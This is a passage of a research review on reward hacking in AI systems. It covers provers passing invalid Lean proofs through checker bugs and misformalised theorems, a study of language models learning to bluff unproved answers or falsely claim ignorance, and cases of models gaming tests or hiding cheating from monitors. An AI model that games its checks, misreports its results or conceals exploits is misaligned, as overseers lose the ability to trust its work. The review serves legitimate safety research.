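DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, had a similar but much smaller problem in 2025. Its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sometimes finished proofs with a command that searches Lean's library for a result. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a frontend bug let this command leave a placeholder in the proof without triggering the usual warning. Lean then reported success for a theorem that had not gone through the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the model's claimed proofs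 relied on this bug.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues take the three proofs as a sign that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The proofs are weak evidence for that, since the command is ordinary and the model might have triggered the bug by chance. The LongCat results are much stronger evidence because the cheating spread during training. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend including the strictest available checks in the training reward, as Meituan eventually did.

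### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel was not at fault in either of these cases, but in the summer of 2026 people found several ways to make it accept an invalid proof. Unlike in the training cases, people were using AI to look for faults or demonstrate them. Nobody has shown that a model learned to exploit the kernel because training rewarded it.

A soundness bug is a bug that lets a checker accept a false statement. Researchers usually demonstrate one by getting the checker to accept a proof of a contradiction. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug can be used to "prove" anything.

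Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The practical risk was small because such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept bad proofs, and the bug did not affect comparator.

Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. The disproof contained no placeholders for missing steps. It was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug that had been fixed in a release three days before Kumar published.

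The Kumar who found the bug is almost certainly the researcher who, together with Garrabrant, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that AI systems would find it easier to manipulate people if they had good models of human psychology. Max and Thomas's post identifies the bug's finder as a co-author of Candle, a formally verified proof checker. Ramana Kumar's publication list includes Candle and two papers about AI systems that tamper with their own feedback. His GreaterWrong author page lists a post about those two papers as well as *Thoughts on Human Models*.

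*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by the creator of Lean, explains what went wrong. In Lean, people can define a new kind of object by listing the ways to build one. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by another list. Such definitions can have parameters, such as the kind of item the list holds, and one definition can appear inside another.

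When the kernel processed a nested definition, it generated and checked an auxiliary version. If the inner definition had a parameter that it never used, the auxiliary version omitted the parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression that filled it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of a contradiction.

Lean's frontend does check these expressions, so writing the definition in the ordinary way would have produced an error. Kumar's file used a program to send the definition directly to the kernel. This is the reverse of the DeepSeek case, where the kernel would have caught a problem that the frontend let through.

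Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July and reported it. De Moura's team fixed the bug within an hour and released the fix the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could be used to fool even comparator, which was then the recommended tool for checking proofs that might be dishonest.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released in August, lists five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Comparator was vulnerable to two of the five. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared to pass in Lean. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to a basic function outside the kernel that extracts part of a text. The company came across the fault while trying out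 GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

Bugs outside the kernel can matter because some proofs rely on other parts of Lean. One command settles a question by compiling a program, running it and accepting the result, so a proof that uses it depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have already produced proofs of contradictions, and they recommend banning the command in evaluations or restricting it carefully.

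Looking for bugs and reward hacking may be hard to tell apart. OpenAI reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and Max thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of them deliberately or whether some emerged when its models cheated in training. He gives no evidence that any emerged that way. But a model that can find a kernel bug when a developer asks for one could also stumble on it during training that rewards accepted proofs, which would then reinforce the exploit.

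### Checking a proof with several programs

Lean stores the complete proof, so anyone can have a second program check it. If the two programs have different bugs, one should reject an invalid proof that the other accepts. Comparator users who also ran an up-to-date version of nanoda, the best-known second checker, were protected against the bugs listed in August.

Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the bug that Kumar exploited in Lean, and it checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. But it had a different bug: it did not verify one of the names in a certain kind of expression. The skipped expression in the disproof was of this kind, so the two programs missed the problem for different reasons.

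Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, and the disproof passed only an older version of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model he used had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had recently become strong enough to find them.

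De Moura thinks the episode shows that a second checker still works, since the fake proof needed two separate bugs and a current version of either program would have rejected it. Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is much less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that had got past a kernel. He compares storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that the spare doesn't start when the first car breaks down.

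Paulson thinks the design of systems like Lean, which store proofs, also contributes to the problem. He argues that these systems tend to put complicated features such as nested definitions into the kernel, where any mistake is dangerous. Isabelle and related systems don't need to store proofs. Their kernels control a protected type of object called a theorem, which other code can create only by having the kernel apply a rule of inference. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

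Paulson's observation is about what second checkers have caught so far, and until recently few people had much reason to submit a malicious proof. It is weaker evidence of how those checkers would perform against a model in training. If the reward requires both checkers to accept, a proof that fools only one gets no reward, so training does not reinforce it. The model would have to exploit a bug in each checker with the same proof before it got any reward. If developers use the second checker only on finished results, the model can learn to fool the first one much more easily.

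The benefit of running several checkers also depends on how different the programs are. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its programmers had copied the way the kernel handled these definitions. Running it alongside the kernel would have added no protection against this bug.

Lean's developers have since added more checkers. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of the new ones, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of consistency, meaning that everything it accepts holds in a mathematical model built from set theory. Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close supervision from Breitner.

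This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code if the proof is correct. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is somewhat circular. However, a bug in the official kernel would matter only if the proof relied on it. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt.

Con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that turns it into a working program has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, a different programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same procedure. The two versions go through different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Con-leche can check Lean's entire main library of mathematics in about 100 seconds, so developers could use it often.

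Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether all this will be enough. Max wins if, within a year of their post, someone publishes an AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who examine it need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. He expects models trained on Lean to cheat as models have in other settings. Thomas also expects more bugs and cheating, but thinks people will spot the fakes quickly because exploits tend to be fragile and look odd. In the Collatz case, writing out the faulty definition as ordinary Lean code produced an error.

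They also worry that a model trained to defeat both Lean and the programs monitoring it could probably fool many people. The Collatz disproof doesn't support this, since it got past two checkers but anyone who reviewed it could see that it was invalid. Surviving 48 hours of expert scrutiny would be harder, and knowing what experts look for would help. But a model might manage it without that knowledge by hiding a small exploit in a proof with millions of lines.

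### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Adding more checkers does not fix a formal statement that fails to match the problem. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Getting a checker to accept the paper's version of the conjecture does not require proving anything difficult.

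Karazoupis exploited the way Lean subtracts natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 is 0, and a difference of 0 does not prove that two numbers are equal. A formal statement can therefore appear to require that two primes add up to a target when it requires only that their sum minus the target is 0 in Lean. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even target from 6 upwards, because their sum, 6, is never larger than the target.

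The proof passed all six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran. He added no axioms and used the standard definitions of arithmetic and primes, so a tampering check like Meituan's would have had nothing obvious to find. When he tested 999,998 even targets, the pair gave the wrong sum for every one except 6 itself.

He set out to write a misleading statement, so his experiment can't show how often such errors happen by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues provide better evidence. They audited five collections of Lean problems used to compare AI provers, about 10,000 problems including later versions of each collection. Their software reported 4,833 possible defects and proved that 398 were real, for instance by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false. Many problems appear in several versions, so these totals count some defects more than once and can't be turned into an error rate.

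The defects they describe are often easy to miss:

- A linear algebra exercise applies only to spaces with a finite number of dimensions, but the Lean version leaves this condition out.
- One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version asks only for the inequality.
- An early version of a problem about repeating sequences contained conditions that contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could solve it without looking at the mathematics.
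- A problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy gives the wrong formula for its solutions, because whoever wrote it swapped two of the variables. No translation into Lean could have fixed that.

Defects like these can raise or lower scores. A contradictory condition gives every prover an unearned point, while a false theorem denies a point to every prover that doesn't cheat. The defects could do more harm in reinforcement learning if false theorems are common in the training set, because a model can earn a reward on a false theorem only by exploiting a fault somewhere in the system.

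Proof checkers do not compare Lean code with what somebody meant it to say, so they cannot find a mismatch between the two. Meituan had two language models read the problem and the formal statement and vote on whether they matched. For its evaluations, it also replaced faulty benchmark statements with versions written by its own model. Both steps rely on models that learned from human language. A system trained without models of humans would have little basis for judging what a problem was intended to mean, so people or other AI systems would have to supply its formal statements and make sure they were right.

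There may be no general method for this. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in a technical sense, than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. Their result is about methods that must work on every possible text, so a mathematician can still check a particular statement, especially a short one.

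Bastounis and colleagues also distinguish between two uses of Lean. In one, a theorem has already been translated correctly, and an AI system has to produce any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the system translates a whole written argument to check whether it is correct. A system that gets stuck on the second task can change the argument, without saying so, until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues report this kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, where the Lean proof does not follow the written one. Lean's acceptance therefore supports the theorem stated in the code but does not show whether the written argument works.

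OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a long-running blog about mathematics in Lean, advises readers to treat such code as an important sign that a result is correct, but to run further tests first if an AI system wrote the code. By the middle of November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

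## A logic task in which models learned to bluff a checker

The fake proofs in Lean passed because of a fault somewhere in the checking. A model can also learn to make false claims when the checker works perfectly, if training rewards one of the possible answers without checking it.

When a model reviewing code calls a program faulty, it can give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. But no finite set of tests can confirm in general that a program is correct. A model rewarded according to tests is therefore rewarded for answering "correct" on every faulty program whose faults the tests miss. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) investigates when reinforcement learning teaches a model to exploit this.

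### Paying for an unproved claim

Most of their experiments used a logic task written in a simple language called Datalog. Each problem has some facts, some rules for deriving new facts, and a goal. The model has to say whether the goal follows. For example:

- Facts: A and B.
- Rules: A and B together give C. C gives D. F gives E.
- Goal: D.

Here D follows, because A and B give C, and C gives D. If we change the second rule to "F gives D", D no longer follows, because nothing gives F. To show this, the model lists everything that does follow, which is A, B and C. The checker confirms that the rules add nothing to the list and that D isn't on it. The real problems have 20 possible facts.

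| Answer | Reward |
|---|---:|
| "It follows", with a valid proof | 1 |
| "It follows", without a valid proof | *b* |
| "It does not follow", with a valid demonstration | *r* |
| "It does not follow", without a valid demonstration | 0 |

When the goal does not follow, no valid proof exists, so a model always earns *b* by claiming that the goal follows. Bottman and Oblomkov call this claim a bluff. An honest answer earns *r* only if the model also gets the demonstration right.

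The experiment rewards the bluff by design so that "it follows" can serve as the counterpart of "correct" in code review. The logic task doesn't require rewarding the bluff, because a checker can confirm either answer. When only valid proofs and demonstrations were rewarded, the models stayed honest on at least 90% of the problems whose goal did not follow, meaning that they gave the right answer.

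The model was a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It was pretrained on human text, as were the other models in the study, so none of them is an example of training without a model of humans. Before reinforcement learning began, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the 3-billion-parameter model on solved problems, which made it more than 90% honest.

### The threshold for honesty

The reinforcement learning algorithm, a version of GRPO, has the model answer each problem eight times. It then subtracts the average reward of those eight answers, as a baseline, from each answer's reward.

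Suppose that *k* of the *n* answers to a problem are bluffs. The rest are honest attempts, and the checker accepts each attempt's demonstration with probability *p*. A bluff earns *b*, and an attempt earns *pr* on average, so the expected group average is

[kb + (n − k)pr] / n

Subtracting this from *b* and from *pr* gives the average result for each kind of answer:

bluff: (n − k)(b − pr) / n

attempt: k(pr − b) / n

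In any group that contains both, training favours the attempts if *pr* is greater than *b* and the bluffs if it is smaller. Honesty should therefore survive when

pr / b > 1

If *r* = 1, *b* = 0.72 and the checker accepts 66% of a model's demonstrations, the ratio is 0.66/0.72, or 0.92. The average reward in a group of four bluffs and four attempts is then 0.69, so the bluffs score 0.03 above average and the attempts 0.03 below. If the checker accepts 77%, the ratio is 1.07 and the average reward is 0.745, so the attempts score 0.025 above average.

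These success rates come from the same model before and after extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and demonstrations. On problems with proofs three levels deep, this training raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained each version three times with *b* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.831, which gives the same ratios as the example. Both versions began about 95% honest. The less skilled one ended 20%, 36% and 47% honest in its three runs, while the more skilled one ended between 78% and 82%.

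The threshold depends on the details of the algorithm. Many versions of GRPO also divide each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this would lower the threshold from 1 to about 0.77 for one of their models, but they did not train any models this way.

### Problems where the unproved claim is true

The simple rule ignores problems whose goal does follow. Training on these teaches the model to say "it follows", which is right, but the same network answers both kinds of problem, so it also becomes more likely to say this when the goal does not follow. With this effect included, a training step increases honesty when

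p̃r / b > 1 + κ

κ = s W₁c / (W₀b)

Here *p̃* is the success rate averaged over problems whose goal does not follow, with more weight on those where the model still varies its answer. *W*₁ measures how much the answers vary on problems whose goal follows, and *W*₀ does the same for problems whose goal does not. A problem that always gets the same answer adds nothing to either. *c* is how much more reward the right answer gets than the wrong one when the goal follows. *s* measures how strongly training on problems whose goal follows changes the answers to problems whose goal does not, and is 1 if the training affects both kinds equally.

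For the model trained on problems two levels deep, *s* was 1.03 at the start, *W*₁ was 1.57 times *W*₀, *c* was about 1 and *b* was 0.6. This makes κ about 2.7, so the ratio needed to exceed about 3.7 for honesty to rise from the first step. But the model soon learned to answer "it follows" almost every time the goal followed, which made *W*₁ and κ small. After fewer than 20 steps, the condition was close to the simple rule again.

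In a run with a ratio a little above 1, honesty can therefore fall before it recovers. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, it fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%. The correction also complicates the comparison between the two versions of the three-level model, because extra training had both raised the success rate and settled the answers on problems whose goal follows, and both changes help the model stay honest.

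### Recovery from just below the threshold

A run that starts slightly below the threshold can recover if the model gets better at producing valid demonstrations, which training encourages because the checker rewards demonstrations only when they are valid. With *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.81, a model with a success rate of 77% has a ratio of 0.95. At 87%, the ratio is 1.07 and training begins to favour honest answers. Until then, bluffs become more common and the model gets less practice at demonstrations. If it stops attempting them before the ratio passes 1, the collapse is permanent.

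Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation by replacing the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Better demonstrations therefore did not increase the reward. At a ratio of 0.95, they trained the two-level model four times with each reward. With the checker, honesty fell below 50% in every run and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. With the lottery, honesty ended at 1% or less in every run. At 0.93, one of two runs with the checker recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 none did.

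Developers can use this by rewarding honest answers heavily at first and reducing the reward later. When Bottman and Oblomkov cut the ratio from 3 to 0.95 after 100 steps, the two-level model stayed at least 89% honest.

### Code review and "I don't know"

Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the experiment with two other tasks. For code review, they used short Python functions, half correct and half with one planted fault. The models were a coding version of Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. A model always earned *b* for answering "correct", and earned *r* for answering "faulty" if it gave an input that exposed the fault.

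The other task was primary-school mathematics. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer was penalized by λ. Adding λ to every reward doesn't change which answers score above the average, so this is the same problem with *b* = λ and *r* = 1 + λ. The model, a smaller Qwen2.5, was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold is a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

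With a quarter of that penalty, the model said "I don't know" on 1% to 3% of problems. With four times that penalty, it did so on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Nothing checked whether the model really didn't know the answer, and the reward made it claim ignorance on problems it could solve.

The table shows the threshold in each case. Bottman and Oblomkov count a run as collapsed if it ends at most 20% honest and as surviving if it ends at least 60% honest. For code review, honesty is the share of faulty programs that the model calls faulty, and for mathematics it is the share of problems that the model answers.

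| Task | Success rate at the start | Highest ratio at which every run collapsed | Lowest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic, two levels | 77% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, after extra training | 86% | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 66% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, after extra training | 77% | None | 1.07 |
| Code review, Qwen2.5 | 73.5% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
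| Code review, Phi-3.5 | 70.8% | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics | 70.1% | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. But most of the figures in the last two columns come from a single run, and the two columns differ widely for code. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen2.5 coder went from catching 66% of faulty programs to catching none, and had recovered to only 39% when training ended.

Raising *r* helps only up to a point. A large reward for exposing faults makes the model more likely to say "faulty" about every program, including correct ones. This becomes the stronger effect when

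p̃r / b > 1 + W₁c / (s′W₀b)

where *W*₁ now refers to correct programs, *W*₀ refers to faulty ones, and *s′* measures how strongly training on faulty programs changes the answers on correct ones. For both coding models, Bottman and Oblomkov put this ceiling at a *pr/b* of about 2.2, so they trained each model once on either side of it.

| | Before training | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
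| Qwen2.5: faulty programs called faulty | 66% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5: correct programs called correct | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5: faulty programs called faulty | 65% | 66% | 87% |
| Phi-3.5: correct programs called correct | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models caught far more faults, but they also called about half of the correct programs faulty. In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen2.5 coder on faulty programs alone. This time its honesty did not fall early in training, but by step 30 it called every correct program faulty.

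### Reading the truth from a model that bluffs

A model could also give false answers because it had lost the ability to tell the two kinds of logic problem apart, which would be a mistake rather than a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested for this with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a network's internal values and compares it with a cutoff. They fitted the probe to the two-level model before reinforcement learning, using the model's internal values at the end of the problem, before it began to answer. At that stage the probe was 99% accurate at telling whether the goal followed.

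They then applied the probe, unchanged, to ten models that had started from this one and collapsed. These models were at most 1% honest. Given one problem of each kind, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models had kept the distinction even though their answers no longer reflected it.

The probe's original cutoff worked less well. Scores for problems whose goal did not follow had moved towards "it follows", so the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them at that cutoff. The scores may have moved because they partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. The evidence is also weaker for the three-level problems, where the probe was only about 90% accurate to begin with.

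The result makes it unlikely that the models bluffed because they could no longer tell what was true. It doesn't show that they used this information when they answered, since a probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. It also doesn't show that they were trying to make the checker, or anyone else, believe something false. The threshold for bluffing depends only on a success rate and two reward values, not on what the checker will think.

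The behavioural definitions that Sahbane and colleagues use don't settle whether this is intentional deception either. A collapsed model says "it follows" whether or not the goal follows, so judged by that answer alone it has no belief about the goal, much like the signaller in their war game that always defends. One way to get the further evidence we would need, similar to Smith and colleagues' test for the whining dog, would be to tell a collapsed model that unproved claims no longer earn anything and see whether it still makes them.

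The case for functional deception is stronger but imperfect. The false claims spread because they were rewarded. However, the program that rewarded them recorded them as unproved, so its record wasn't false in the way that the Lean checks' results were. By contrast, in ordinary code review, a test suite that missed the fault would record a pass.

The threshold also has no term for what people think or approve of, so we should expect a model that had never learned about people to respond to the same rewards. These experiments can't confirm that, because every model had learned from human text.

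### When reward rises and correctness falls

Researchers disagree about how much harm false acceptances do in general. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts, one in which a model trained with an imperfect verifier merely keeps any existing tendency to exploit the verifier, and another in which training amplifies that tendency.

Theory has tended to support the more reassuring account. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied verifiers that make random mistakes. In their analysis, the outcome depends on a single number:

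J = share of correct answers accepted − share of incorrect answers accepted

If *J* is positive, the checker's mistakes only slow learning, and incorrect answers eventually disappear. If *J* is negative, incorrect answers replace correct ones. A test suite that passes 90% of correct programs and 40% of faulty ones has a *J* of 0.5, so a model should still learn from it. Bottman and Oblomkov describe their threshold as the same law, with the payment *b* in place of the share of incorrect answers the checker accepts.

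Results from real test suites partly agree. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that training on weak suites did not increase the share of false acceptances on average. But close to half of the reward that leaked through these suites went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks.

A verifier's mistakes can do much more harm when they follow a pattern than when they are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin their answers with it, and their working was still mostly correct, but they stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write something resembling a Python program with an invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.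 The verifier's error rate at the start of training was not enough to predict which of these would happen.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when a model's reward can rise while it gives fewer correct answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. If it accepts a share *A* of all answers, and a share *q* of those are false acceptances, the share of all answers that are correct is *A*(1 − *q*). Correctness falls when

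A × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which A rises)

For example, suppose the checker goes from accepting 60% of answers to accepting 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 60%. The reward has gone up by a third, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 42% to 32%.

Wrong answers that the checker accepts can become more common even though they earn no more reward than correct ones, because training can reinforce whichever accepted answer the model already gives more often.

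Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. The model had already been trained on examples of correct answers, of copied hints and of rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

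A monitor with access only to the verifier's decisions could not have detected this from the training data. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are not. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record. A monitor needs other information about which answers are correct. When the researchers fully checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model got 95.2% right.

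### Which verifiers do the most damage

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of degraded verifier. They trained a model to explain decisions made by access rules, such as whether an AI agent may use a certain tool. The model had to name which of the situation's ten features mattered. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could calculate exactly which features mattered and give each explanation a true score. The researchers recorded this score while training the model with each kind of verifier.

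Before training, the researchers also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The table covers the exact verifier and four of the seven kinds. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Some experiments had two runs.

| What the verifier rewarded | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| The exact score | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
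| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Naming the features that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| The exact score, misreading 15% of features at random | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| The exact score, misreading 30% of features at random | 30.8% | 0.641 |

When the verifier checked only whether an explanation named enough features, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it named eight features although three settled the decision. In the first run, that verifier's score on new problems reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. Rewarding only the decision did less harm, but the model also learned almost nothing, because every answer soon earned full reward and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect.

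Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations too highly on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low. The two verifiers that allowed padding were optimistic, while random misreading made the verifier pessimistic. The researchers estimate that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking. But a verifier with 30% misreading did about as much total damage as the worst optimistic one.

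Other faults did little or no harm. Leaving out one rule, or having a language model read the explanations, changed the scores but still ranked the explanations mostly in the right order, and the model learned about as well as it did with the exact verifier.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models. In all ten runs, rewarding enough features lowered the true score relative to training with the exact verifier. But the drop was less than half as large as in the original experiment, and they could not explain why.

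They recommend choosing a pessimistic verifier when an exact one isn't available. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, that would mean giving no reward for an unproved claim, which kept the models honest. The advice is harder to follow in code review, because if a model were never rewarded for answering "correct", it would have no incentive to say it about any program.

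## What the cases share and where they differ

Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded false claims to find out when a model would start making them. In most of the other cases, the flaw in the check surprised the researchers.

| Case | What the check measured | What it missed or got wrong | Human data | Represented the truth? | What revealed the fault | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
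| Eurisko's H59 | Which heuristic made each discovery | False names in the record | Hand-written rules, simple models of users | No sign of it | Very high worth for no useful work | Code that heuristics could not modify |
| Avida organisms | Speed of new mutants | Their speed outside the test | None | No | Rising replication rates | Measuring speed in the main population |
| CycleGAN | Realism and reconstruction | Photograph details in the map | Photographs and maps | It encoded the missing details | Details that reappeared from blank areas | Noise, filters or an extra channel, in part |
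| Evolved designs in simulators | Simulated performance | Physically impossible results | None | No | Scores that were too good or came too soon | Better physics, in most cases |
| GenProg | Test results | Programs that were still broken | The code it was repairing | No | Sudden perfect scores | New scoring rules |
| o3 on METR's tasks | Correct output and speed | False matches and running times | Human text | Often, judging by its answers | High scores and transcripts | Instructions made little difference |
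| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Compiling and the theorem's wording | Changes to the theorem's meaning | Human text | Unknown | A surge in the pass rate | A stricter check, in part |
| Models on the logic task | Proofs and demonstrations | False claims without proofs | Human text | Yes, on two-level problems | Comparison with known answers | Rewarding only valid proofs and demonstrations |

Most of these faults were found because a result looked too good. A system that cheated rarely, or raised its score only a little, might have escaped notice. Many HCAST tasks give only a pass or a fail, so a cheating run can't stand out by its score, and METR had another model read the outputs instead.

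The cases are also far from a random sample. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Such stories can show that something is possible and how it works, but not how often it happens.

### Conditions for misreporting

Misreporting became common in these systems when the check accepted some wrong outputs, a search or training procedure favoured whatever the check accepted, and the system's outputs varied enough to include some of those wrong outputs.

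Bottman and Oblomkov derive an expression that brings these together. Suppose that a model answers the same logic problem *n* times, and that the goal does not follow. The average push that training gives towards the honest answer is

(n − 1) h (1 − h) (H − B)

Here *h* is the probability of an honest answer, *H* is the average reward for an honest answer, and *B* is the average reward for a bluff. If *B* is greater than *H*, the push is towards bluffing. If the model never bluffs on a problem, *h* is 1 and the push is zero, no matter how large the reward for a bluff would have been. For a given difference in reward, the push is about 25 times as strong when half the answers are bluffs as when 1% are.

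In Babak Hodjat's experiment, from the same collection as the Avida story, the check accepted no wrong outputs. He used evolutionary search to find rules for choosing which of several input signals to forward. The search found solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected that the search had exploited a bug in the scoring, so they tried every possible case, but the solution got them all right. It had saved rules by relying on the order in which the software applied them. The logic task gave a similar result when only valid proofs and demonstrations earned a reward.

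LongCat shows the effect of changing what training rewards. Meituan's change to the reward left the old checks as easy to fool, but a proof that fooled them no longer earned a reward if the stricter check caught it. Fakes then made up a much smaller share of the proofs that passed the old checks. Bottman and Oblomkov also describe an experiment by Li and others, who used the direction in which training first pushed the model to predict whether an auditing scheme would suppress reward hacking. Their predictions were correct in 33 of 39 runs.

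However, a person or model that can deliberately look for faults can find them without a training procedure that favours them. Karazoupis found one this way in how Lean subtracts, and Zeng and colleagues asked their models to find faults and got many. Every deliberate search described here involves a person or a model that learned from human text.

The same study by Zeng and colleagues shows why it matters which outputs a system can reach. Even when the tests were in a separate sandbox, Claude Opus 5 hacked them about three times as often if it had read the checking code. The loopholes were the same either way, but a model that had read the code was far more likely to produce an output that exploited one.

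### The extra condition for concealment

Feldt's brakes made the simulator record the wrong force, but nothing in the search favoured brakes whose real force was hard to see. Concealment also requires conditions that reward a system both for doing something and for keeping a check from detecting it. In Avida, the fixed inputs distinguished the test from the main population. In CycleGAN, one check rewarded the network for storing details of the photograph, and another penalised maps in which those details were visible.

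With only the reconstruction check, training would not have pushed CycleGAN to keep the details faint. Removing the cue from Avida was less effective, because some organisms still passed the randomised test by chance. A system can therefore pass a brief test without a cue.

Randomising worked better in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, which Lehman and colleagues also describe. The researchers wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but they always alternated the two. The networks that evolved ignored what each object was and ate every other one. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem, probably because each network met many objects, so one lucky guess helped it little.

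Developers can create the conditions for concealment by adding a second check, as in the loan experiment Smith and colleagues discuss. METR reports that OpenAI has seen something similar in reward hacking, where training models not to exploit a task sometimes made their cheating harder for a monitor to detect.

### Which cases count as deception

The clearest cases of functional deception are the Avida organisms, Feldt's brakes and LongCat's fake proofs. In each, the search or training kept a behaviour because it had produced a misleading result.

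H59 probably qualifies too. Its false entries raised its worth, and Eurisko could delete heuristics whose worth fell too low, though Lenat doesn't say whether H59 was ever at risk. GenProg's empty list qualifies, but the program that deleted the expected answers does not, because the deletion helped its competitors just as much. o3 probably qualifies, because METR thinks it learned to cheat from training that rewarded cheating, though METR saw only its behaviour after training.

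Intentional deception also requires a system to represent the truth, which rules out the simplest systems. METR mentions an older agent that exploited the racing game CoastRunners without any general knowledge of what the objects in the game were, so it could not have known that it was cheating. The programs in Avida, GenProg and the simulators also lacked the knowledge to recognize that they were cheating.

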